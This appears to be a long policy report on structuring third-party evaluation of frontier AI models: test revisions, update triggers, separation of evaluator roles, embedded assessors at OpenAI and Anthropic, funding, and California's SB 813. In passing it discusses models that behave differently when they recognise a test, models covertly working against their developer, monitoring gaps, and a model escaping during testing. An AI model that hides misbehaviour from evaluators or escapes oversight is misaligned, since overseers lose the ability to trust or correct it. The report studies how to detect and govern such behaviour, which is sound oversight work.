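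Other changes of harness have had modest effects. METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, and ran five models on the old tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, o3's two results were almost identical. These results would have been hard to predict, so an evaluator should run some models on both harnesses before it relies on a new one.

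### Configuration drift

Configuration drift occurs when a deployed system gradually departs from the one the evaluator examined. This can happen even if the weights stay the same. For example, a developer might let the model work for longer, give it a web browser, or relax a filter that annoys customers by blocking harmless requests.

Whether a result stays valid after a change depends on what it is supposed to show. In the example, the evaluator tested the model with its filters off, so relaxing a filter leaves the 30% completion rate valid. But the regulator required safeguards because of that rate, and relaxing the filter may undo them. The scheme would have to track the safeguards under a separate result.

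Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes of this kind can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one fails. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance, respond to events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in the live system. Several contributors work for organisations that might do the additional auditing, but the problem they describe is real. The paper doesn't measure how often findings would lapse, and if they lapsed every week, developers and regulators would probably stop paying attention.

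A model can also differ from the tested version as soon as it is deployed. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build. TNW also reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5% after Astra's launch, using a reasoning level that customers can't buy. A regulator worried about model theft may still find the higher score useful, but a customer needs the lower one.

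Even if all the versions match, the model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average score can't reveal this. If half the situations look realistic and half are obvious tests, a model that misbehaves in all the realistic ones and none of the tests has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. They recommend limiting safety claims to the conditions that produced the evidence. A version record shows those conditions but not how the model behaves outside them.

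### Rules for changing the test

The invented scheme could sort changes to its protocol and harness into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Example | Old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | Cannot affect a score | A spelling correction in the guidance for evaluators | Stay valid |
| Comparable | Could affect scores, but tests show that the effect is small | Faster software with the same functions | Stay valid, with a note |
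| Breaking | Shifts scores, or nobody has shown that it doesn't | A new network or a longer time limit | Expire after a transition period |

The default matters most here. If an untested change counted as comparable, the institute would save money by not testing it.

Showing that results remain comparable after a change can take many runs. At a completion rate of around 20%, the institute would need about 500 runs on each edition to measure the difference to within five percentage points. If the change fixes a specific fault, checking the logs takes less work. When the institute removes the open password file, it can check the logs for earlier runs that opened it. Results can stand if none of their runs opened the file, and the evaluator has to repeat only the others.

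For larger changes, the institute should keep a set of reference models and run them on every new edition. Open-weight models are the safest choice because the institute can store its own copies, which no developer can withdraw. The set should include weak models, strong models and several near the threshold, since METR's revision raised some models' results and lowered others'. If open-weight models are all well below the threshold, the scheme could require developers to keep some retired models available.

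Evaluators and developers also need notice of serious faults. Epoch published its warning a month before the corrected scores, so readers knew to treat the old scores with care. A scheme should likewise publish a warning as soon as it has good evidence of a serious fault, even if it doesn't yet know how large the effect is.

Transition periods in older fields can last for years. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, moved to a new edition in 2022. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, lists the deadlines. Most new evaluations under the old edition ended in June 2024, but evaluators may combine the new edition with requirements written for the old one until the end of 2027. An AI model may be obsolete by then, so the invented scheme could allow 60 days for an ordinary new edition and none for a network whose solution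 has leaked.

Old results should stay in the register, labelled "superseded" if the test was sound and a newer edition has replaced it, or "withdrawn" if the test or the run was faulty. If the institute withdraws a score that had cleared a model, the developer should have a short deadline for a new test and should add temporary safeguards if it misses it. The scheme should forbid silent edits. TNW reports that Fortune found OpenAI had altered five figures in its Astra launch post after publishing it. One hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

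### Product updates under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria also have rules for changes to the product. Governments accept one another's certificates under an arrangement called the CCRA. Each certificate covers one version of a product, such as a smart card, and re-evaluating every update would be slow and costly. The CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) therefore separates minor changes from major ones.

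The developer writes an impact analysis report that describes each change and its effect on the product's security. After a minor change, the product goes through a process called maintenance. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* explains that the original certificate then also applies to the changed version. A major change requires a re-evaluation. The CCRA rules are a minimum that countries may add to, as stated in an earlier edition, CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2012). The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) takes the same general approach.

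Japan's rules include safeguards against abuse of certificate maintenance. IPA, the government agency that runs the Japanese scheme, allows maintenance only for changes that the developer can verify on its own responsibility, without an outside evaluation. New products and functions don't qualify. The developer must submit its report to the laboratory that did the original evaluation, so it can't look for a more lenient laboratory. Maintenance also doesn't extend the life of the certificate, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

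IPA also requires developers to consider both the latest change and the total change since the original certificate. An AI scheme should do the same. Suppose a model completes 10% of its runs and each update adds three percentage points. No single update looks important, but after four the model completes 22% and has crossed the threshold.

The rest of the method transfers only in part. The maker of a smart card can list the parts of the program it changed and explain which security functions depend on them. A developer can do the same for a filter, a tool or a harness. But further training can alter all of a model's weights, and nobody can reliably tell from the new weights whether the model has become better at hacking. Without a test, an impact analysis of new weights would be mostly guesswork.

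### Who decides that a change is major

The developer is the first to know about a change to its model, but it saves time and money if the change counts as minor. The evaluator's interests conflict, since it earns a fee for every new test but wants to keep the developer as a customer. The institute has neither interest and knows what the test is sensitive to, so it should decide doubtful cases. The developer should be able to appeal to the panel.

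The rules can settle most cases in advance by listing events that always trigger a new evaluation:

- The developer releases new or further trained weights.
- The model gains a tool, internet access or a much larger token budget.
- A safeguard that the regulator relied on becomes weaker.
- The institute makes a breaking change to the test.
- The regulator changes the threshold or decision rule, and the recorded runs are too few to apply it.
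- An incident or a complaint provides evidence that the model can do more than its score predicted.
- A year has passed since the last evaluation.

Developers could fairly object to the first trigger because they change some models every few weeks and can't wait for a full evaluation each time. A short screening test could meet most of this objection. Suppose the evaluator does ten runs on each new set of weights and orders a full evaluation if the model completes two or more. If an update has raised the true completion rate from 5% to 30%, the test will detect the increase about 85% of the time. If the rate is still 5%, the test will give a false alarm about 9% of the time. The developer could release the update after a clean screening, as long as the full evaluation still took place every year.

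A developer might also not report a change. To detect this, the evaluator could send the public version of the model a fixed set of questions every day and look for shifts in the answers. This would catch careless developers more often than dishonest ones, who might recognise the evaluator's account and serve it the old model. The penalty for not reporting a change therefore has to outweigh the gain from hiding it. The scheme could treat a model as over the threshold from the date of any unreported major change until it passes a new evaluation.

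The institute is the first to know about a change to the test, but it has an incentive not to call the change "breaking", because that would mean paying for new runs and perhaps admitting that past scores were wrong. The regulator should make that decision, after seeing the reference models' results on both editions. A small repair could still take effect the same day if the institute marks new scores as provisional until the regulator decides.

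### Frozen tests and frequent revision

A scheme could avoid many of these decisions by never changing its test. Scores from different years would be comparable, and nobody could move a model across the threshold by editing the protocol. Researchers who study trends need this stability, as METR's two doubling times illustrate.

But models keep changing after a test is frozen. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, and within 18 months frontier models could recite parts of it. Private items leak more slowly, but they also become too easy. METR introduced its enlarged suite at the end of January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Freezing a test would also preserve its errors, which in FrontierMath affect 42% of the problems.

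For a safety threshold, validity matters more than a long series of comparable scores. The regulator in the example needs to know whether this year's model is dangerous, and it gains little from an exact comparison with a model from three years ago. But it also needs to treat competitors alike. If one developer's model was tested on the old network in March and another's on a harder one in April, the second might avoid safeguards only because it was tested later.

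Fixed editions meet both needs reasonably well. The institute could issue one every six months and evaluate every new model on it, making only urgent repairs between editions. Each edition would keep some private tasks from the last one, so the institute could tell whether scores shifted because of the models or the tasks. These shared tasks will eventually leak, so the institute would have to replace a few of them each time. Scores would then be fairly comparable between neighbouring editions but only roughly comparable across many.

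## Which functions one institution may hold together

The invented scheme now has work for six organisations besides the developer: the institute, the evaluator, the accreditation body, the regulator, the appeal panel and the oversight body. A young field may not have enough qualified people to staff six. It would be much cheaper to let one firm write the test, run it, announce the result and answer complaints, and some AI certification already comes close to this. Critics usually object that such a firm would have a conflict of interest, but that objection alone isn't enough to decide which functions to separate.

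### The argument for separation

The argument starts from the claim that a body that gains from a particular result will tend to reach it, even without fraud. For example, an evaluator who hopes for another contract may look harder for reasons to discard a completion than for reasons to keep it.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers better evidence of a tendency than a single scandal, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions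 just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. AI evaluators may also be harder to sway than Gujarat's auditors, since many chose the work because they worry about AI. And some companies decide against their own interest, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra as Critical.

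The argument also depends on a second claim, that each function gives its holder room to act on a preference. Suppose a model has a true completion rate of 30%, and the scheme requires safeguards for any model with two or more completions in ten attempts. Honest testing would clear this model by chance about 15% of the time. Suppose also that one firm holds every function and slightly favours its customer. As owner, it picks a time limit that lowers the completion rate to 25%, which raises the chance of clearance to 24%. As evaluator, it scores 10% of completions as failures, which raises the chance to 31%. As appeal body, it upholds half the appeals from developers whose models had exactly two completions, which raises the chance to 45%.

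An outsider would struggle to prove any one of these choices wrong, but together they triple the chance that the model is exempt from safeguards. The right to choose the decision rule matters even more. Under the lower-bound rule, which requires five completions in ten to trigger safeguards, the model would be exempt 85% of the time even with honest testing.

Dividing the functions among several bodies helps only if those bodies have different interests and can see the work. Three firms that all depend on the same developer would probably have the same bias, and an appeal panel that reads only a summary can't find a discarded evaluation run.

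A scheme has the strongest reason to separate two functions when one exists to catch mistakes in the other, as with hearing appeals and making the original decisions. When two functions contribute to the same result, such as writing a test and running it, outside oversight is often enough to let one institution hold both.

### What conformity assessment allows

The ISO/IEC standards roughly follow this reasoning. They forbid fewer combinations of functions than one might expect, but when they let one organisation combine functions, they often require different people to carry them out.

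| Functions in one body | Position in conformity assessment | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol owner and evaluator | Allowed | The evaluator must manage risks to its impartiality |
| Evaluator and decision-maker | Allowed | In certification, someone who took no part in the evaluation must decide |
| Decision-maker and appeal body | Allowed for a first appeal | People who took no part in the original work must decide or approve |
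| Evaluator and accreditation body | Forbidden | The accreditation body would be approving itself and its competitors |
| Developer and protocol owner | No general ban | Other interested parties should have a say |
| Developer and evaluator | Allowed for testing, forbidden for certification | A developer's test of its own product is first-party |
| Developer and decision-maker | Allowed only as a declaration | Readers can see that the developer is vouching for itself |
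| Developer and appeal body | No provision | An appeal is a request from the developer to somebody else |

An evaluator that owns its protocol knows the test well and can repair it quickly. METR, for instance, found and published an error in its own time-horizon calculation. But the evaluator may also design the test around its own tools or be slow to admit faults. Letting a second evaluator run the same test reduces both risks, so it is usually tolerable for one institution to own a protocol and run the evaluations.

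One institution can also both evaluate and decide when the decision involves little judgement. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, lets a certifier do its own testing, provided that someone who took no part in the testing makes the certification decision. In the invented scheme, the regulator has fixed the threshold and the decision rule, so the evaluator only applies them. A threshold expressed in words, like OpenAI's, would leave the evaluator too much discretion.

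An AI scheme should require more independence in appeals than the ISO/IEC standards do. A colleague of the original decision-maker may be independent enough to correct a label on a building-material certificate, but not to rule on a customer's legal duty.

Developers face the firmest limits. Under ISO/IEC 17065, neither a certifier nor any other part of its legal entity may design, make or supply the certified product. The certifier also may not offer its clients consultancy, because if it told a developer how to build a safeguard, it would later be judging its own advice. AI evaluators should take this ban seriously, since developers often want the people who find a weakness to help repair it. A developer's own laboratory can still be accredited for testing under ISO/IEC 17025, so it could supply useful measurements to a scheme. However, somebody else should repeat any measurements used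 to decide whether the developer needs safeguards.

Conformity assessment has no general rule against developers owning a protocol, and manufacturers help write many product standards. Manufacturer involvement works better in an industry with hundreds of manufacturers than in one where a few developers could agree on a test they all pass.

### Scarce experts, slow decisions and shared blame

Opponents of separation can point to a shortage of experts. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on ExploitBench, not including engineering costs. Evaluators also have to examine the whole run. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. If only three groups can do this work well,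 a rule limiting each to one function wastes their knowledge.

But the functions require different skills. Writing and running a hacking test require the same few specialists, and conformity assessment allows one body to do both. Setting a tolerable level of risk requires public authority. An appeal panel needs three people for a few weeks at a time, and it can borrow a specialist from an evaluator that has never worked for the developer. The shortage of specialists therefore justifies letting one institution own the protocol and run the evaluation, but it justifies few other combinations.

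Involving more bodies can also slow decisions. This would be a serious objection if the public were unprotected while those bodies deliberated, or if several organisations had to agree before anyone could stop a dangerous test. The invented scheme avoids both problems by applying temporary safeguards as soon as the results arrive and letting any of three parties order a stop. The remaining delay mostly burdens the developer, which is a reason for short deadlines.

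The objection about blame has better evidence. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, each missed the open internet connection in their tests. A scheme with six organisations has more opportunities for such misunderstandings, but it can reduce them and still keep the functions separate by giving each duty to one named holder. Merging the organisations wouldn't reliably solve the problem, since OpenAI had similar confusion within one company before the Hugging Face breach.

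Combining functions has drawbacks, but it is better than separating them when only one organisation can run the test competently, or when no duty depends on the result and readers can judge it for themselves. Another safeguard then has to replace the separation, such as having outsiders rescore a random sample of the work from the original logs. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 results a year and shades ten of them in its customers' favour. A reviewer who checks ten results at random has about a 92% chance of picking at least one shaded result. The reviewer needs the logs because repeating the test might give a different score by chance, and the evaluator must not be able to edit those logs.

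The permission to combine functions should expire, perhaps after two years or when a second evaluator qualifies. Otherwise, the first organisation would have a reason to keep others from qualifying. Even a small scheme should send appeals to an outside panel, since a panel costs almost nothing when there are no disputes.

### AIUC as certifier and insurer

AIUC is a hard case because it combines more functions than most certifiers and has a plausible reason to do so. It sponsors the AIUC-1 standard and licenses its auditors. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while Schellman collects audit evidence, writes detailed reports and gives guidance on certification. AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents.

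Charging vendors for certification gives a certifier a reason to be lenient, but this can be offset if the certifier also insures the products and has to pay when they fail. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to both inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, the name now used by several large German testing and inspection organisations.

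How much discipline insurance provides depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a vendor pays one company $20,000 to certify its agent and $40,000 to insure it for a year, and the agent is so badly protected that it has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss that year. The expected loss is $100,000, so the company would lose $40,000 on average if it kept the whole risk. If it passed 80% of both the premium and the losses to other insurers, it would keep $28,000 in revenue against an expected loss of $20,000. It would then gain $8,000 on average by certifying an agent it should have rejected.

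Insurance also pays only for losses that a policy covers, and a policy may exclude harm to strangers or a disaster that affects many companies at once. When a certified agent fails, an insurer may prefer to find that the failure fell outside the certificate's scope, because otherwise it might have to pay the claim and admit a fault in the test.

Schellman's involvement is a real safeguard because a second firm sees the evidence. But AIUC chose Schellman and still makes the decision. Schellman also credits a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders with developing the standard. Many of them presumably buy AI agents and would want a strict test, so their influence should help, but they are poorly placed to spot leniency towards a particular vendor.

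These arrangements are probably acceptable for a voluntary certificate, because buyers can ignore it or commission their own tests. If a regulator came to rely on AIUC-1, AIUC could keep the standard and the quarterly tests, but another certifier should make the certification decisions and an accreditation body should approve the auditors. Appeals should then go to people with no stake in the fee or the claim, and AIUC would also have to disclose how much of the insured risk it keeps.

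### Evaluators inside the developer

Separation can also limit what an evaluator sees, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. OpenAI says its outside testing has broadly taken three forms: independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of its methods, and experts trying out a model on tasks from their own field. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such work often came shortly before release, too late to catch something like the Hugging Face incident, which arose during development. Tests of the finished model also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers its internal use of AI.

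Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit them and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for evaluators too. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, dated 18 September, sets five minimum conditions for the arrangement:

- The evaluator is independent, keeps full editorial control and takes no payment that depends on its findings.
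- The developer admits several organisations and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
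- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The letter covers the conditions for the work rather than its content. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. A claim such as "our monitoring covers all internal use of this model" is specific enough for an evaluator to try to disprove. But a developer can avoid making claims that would fail, so evaluators need the right to add their own. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

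### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal between the four organisations, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* shows.

| Organisation | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
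| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by analysing model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

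Under the publication rules Apollo negotiated, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find it in the logs, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but couldn't disclose that the system had been off.

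Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. The right is useful because it prevents a company from withholding evidence without readers knowing, but it is much weaker than editorial control.

The critics mainly complain that this isn't the access Altman promised. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages may matter as much as the models, because they could help an assessor understand, for example, why staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also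 regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI supports another of the magazine's criticisms by acknowledging, in a footnote to its own announcement, that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

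OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for turning what they learn informally into statements from the company. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reports that this can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than outside evaluators usually see.

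The programme lets outsiders examine matters that earlier tests missed, and OpenAI started it voluntarily. A pilot of a few months is also a sensible way to find out what works. But outsiders clearly have less access than employees, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has given outsiders part of the evaluator's function, but it still sets the scope and decides what the findings mean for a model's release.

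The four organisations also differ in how independent they are. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of OpenAI's training against covert misbehaviour, so it already knows some of the methods it will assess. That makes it much better at finding faults, but there is a small risk that it will judge the methods too leniently. Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy, which may well make OpenAI's models safer. But if Goodfire later had to decide whether the training runs it had helped to fix were safe, it would be judging its own work.

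Anthropic has made nearly the opposite trade. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluator access comparable to an employee's, though many details are still open. But Accenture, the consulting firm it chose first, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a December 2025 agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Forum's letter, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, would exclude an evaluator that has other significant commercial business with the developer. An evaluator in Accenture's position might have full access and still hesitate to publish its findings. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would help because METR has no such business to lose.

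### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. These levels describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see of a model.

| Level | What the audit provides | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
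| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

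The scale discourages readers from treating every audit as proof. OpenAI's assessors will see a lot of non-public information, which suggests AAL-2, but OpenAI chooses much of what they see. Readers therefore have to trust that OpenAI hasn't selected the most flattering training run or the most cautious employees, and none of the assessments could rule out deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. To enforce such rules, the paper recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation or otherwise hold the auditor accountable. The paper's contributors include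 staff of AIUC, Apollo, METR and Transluce, so the new body would oversee some of the proposal's supporters.

This body would also combine several functions. If it both admitted auditors and later inspected them, it might be reluctant to find that it should never have admitted one. Accreditation bodies already face this conflict, but what they learn from inspections makes their approvals better informed. A fair safeguard would be to let auditors appeal to a public authority, which could also order an inspection when the body doesn't want one.

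### Whether inspection improved financial audits

Brundage and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, as their model. Congress created it in 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It sets auditing standards, registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, appoints the board, approves its standards and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties. The PCAOB therefore combines standard-setting, inspection and discipline, but does not decide the final appeal.

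The best evidence on whether PCAOB inspections work comes from comparing auditors who faced them with auditors who didn't. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect firms on their territory, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The comparison is imperfect because countries that refused access may differ in other ways.

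*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) relies on the fact that the inspection regime reached different companies at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once a company's auditor had come under the regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This measures credibility rather than accuracy, but both studies support the view that inspection seems likely to have improved audits. Neither shows that it would have prevented another Enron.

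Inspection hasn't made audits reliably good. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors often choose risky audits, so these figures overstate the failure rate among all audits. Stricter inspection would also raise the figures even if the quality of the audits stayed the same.

Oversight also drove firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that those that left tended to be lower in quality. AI evaluation has far fewer organisations than auditing. An AI inspectorate would have to phase in its requirements, or the cost of complying might drive out good small evaluators along with bad ones.

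An inspector can also fail to keep its plans secret. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. Some of its staff then reworked the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. Evaluators will want to hire people who know how an AI inspectorate works, so the inspectorate would need a waiting period before its staff could join an evaluator. It would also need to choose what to inspect at random, close to the inspection date.

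The comparison is limited because PCAOB inspectors could check audits against detailed accounting and auditing rules developed over decades, while AI inspectors would often have to decide what good work looks like as they went along. At first, they would be better at finding missing logs, undisclosed payments and changed scores than at judging whether a test for deception measures deception.

### Who should pay the evaluators

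If developers chose and paid evaluators directly, even a good inspectorate would have to work against the evaluators' incentives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is funding Accenture's work itself because of the urgency, but says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spending on this scale could pay to train many evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a large stake in its relationship with one developer.

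An evaluator funded by charity avoids direct payment from AI companies but can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This doesn't show that any donor has influenced a result. An evaluator can easily address the problem by asking large donors to disclose such stakes and publishing the answers.

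Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each frontier AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the 2025 levels they cite. A non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period. The Gujarat experiment gives this proposal some support, since it also used a central pool and took the choice of auditor away from the audited company.

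The proposed amounts look modest beside Anthropic's plan, which averages at least $200 million a year for one developer and one partner. A larger percentage would fix that. Protecting the fund from the developers' shared interests is harder. A pool stops one company from rewarding a lenient assessor, but all the contributors may want cheap and undemanding assessments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company could threaten to leave after a bad report.

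A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers rather than from the audit firms it inspects, although the audited companies still pay for their audits. An AI levy could fund both the inspectorate and the evaluations. Government funding from general taxes would also end financial dependence on developers, but a legislature can reduce it in any budget, perhaps under pressure from those developers.

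In the invented scheme, each developer would pay a levy based on its spending, and the oversight body would assign an accredited evaluator to each model. If several were qualified, it would choose one at random. The body would fund evaluators for several years at a time, so that an evaluator could publish an unwelcome result without having to lay off staff. The developer could object to an evaluator that worked for a competitor, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

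## How existing arrangements divide the functions

Several laws and programmes from 2026 cover part of the invented scheme's work, though no government has built a scheme with as many separate bodies. Governments have also recognised one another's security evaluations of IT products since the late 1990s. These arrangements can be compared by who holds each of the five functions. Some also provide for approving evaluators, a job that lawmakers seem to find easier to assign than any of the five.

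### California: approved evaluators without an agreed test

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of evaluators called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate them. An IVO must have shown that it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose the metrics and methods for doing so.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It sets no date for the first designation, so the state may have no IVOs until after that deadline.

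The agency has to consider whether an applicant is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from these companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency's suspension procedures must cover conflicts of interest, poor documentation, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, among other problems.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, but it doesn't have to publish a test or make two IVOs use the same one. Two IVOs could set different time limits for the same hacking task, and both could keep their designation.

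Nobody sets a threshold either. No company has to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. If someone harmed by a model sues, evidence that an auditor followed one of the identified standards is relevant but doesn't decide the case. A judge or jury might therefore be the first to rule on what an IVO's finding means.

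Every IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report that summarises its methods and describes relevant changes in its funding and governance. Readers could use these reports to track changes in an evaluator's methods, but not to learn which model version it tested. SB 813 gives developers no appeal against an IVO's findings. People who suspect misconduct can report it through the channel in AB 1405, which the same agency will run. SB 813 assigns no duties for responding to a model that escapes during a test.

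### What California's earlier versions assigned

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Its author replaced that text with a plan for AI in March 2025 and then changed the plan several times, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| | Attorney General version (2025) | Commission version (January to August 2026) | Final law |
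|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates evaluators | Attorney General | A new commission, and later its parent agency under the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the standards | Each private organisation | By June, the commission | Not assigned; IVOs propose their own methods |
| Who decides whether a model passes | The private organisation | By June, auditors applying the commission's standards | Not assigned |
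| Who decides when an update needs a new assessment | The private organisation | Not assigned, though standards had to cover reassessment | Not assigned |
| Effect of a good result in court | A defence, later weakened to a presumption of reasonable care | None specified | Relevant but not conclusive |

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given most of the functions to one private organisation. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), this organisation would have certified models, withdrawn certificates, received developers' incident reports and set the technical threshold at which an update needed a new certificate. It would also have audited its own independence from the AI industry. The Attorney General could have revoked its designation if a certified model caused significant harm, but couldn't have modified its plan for doing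 the work.

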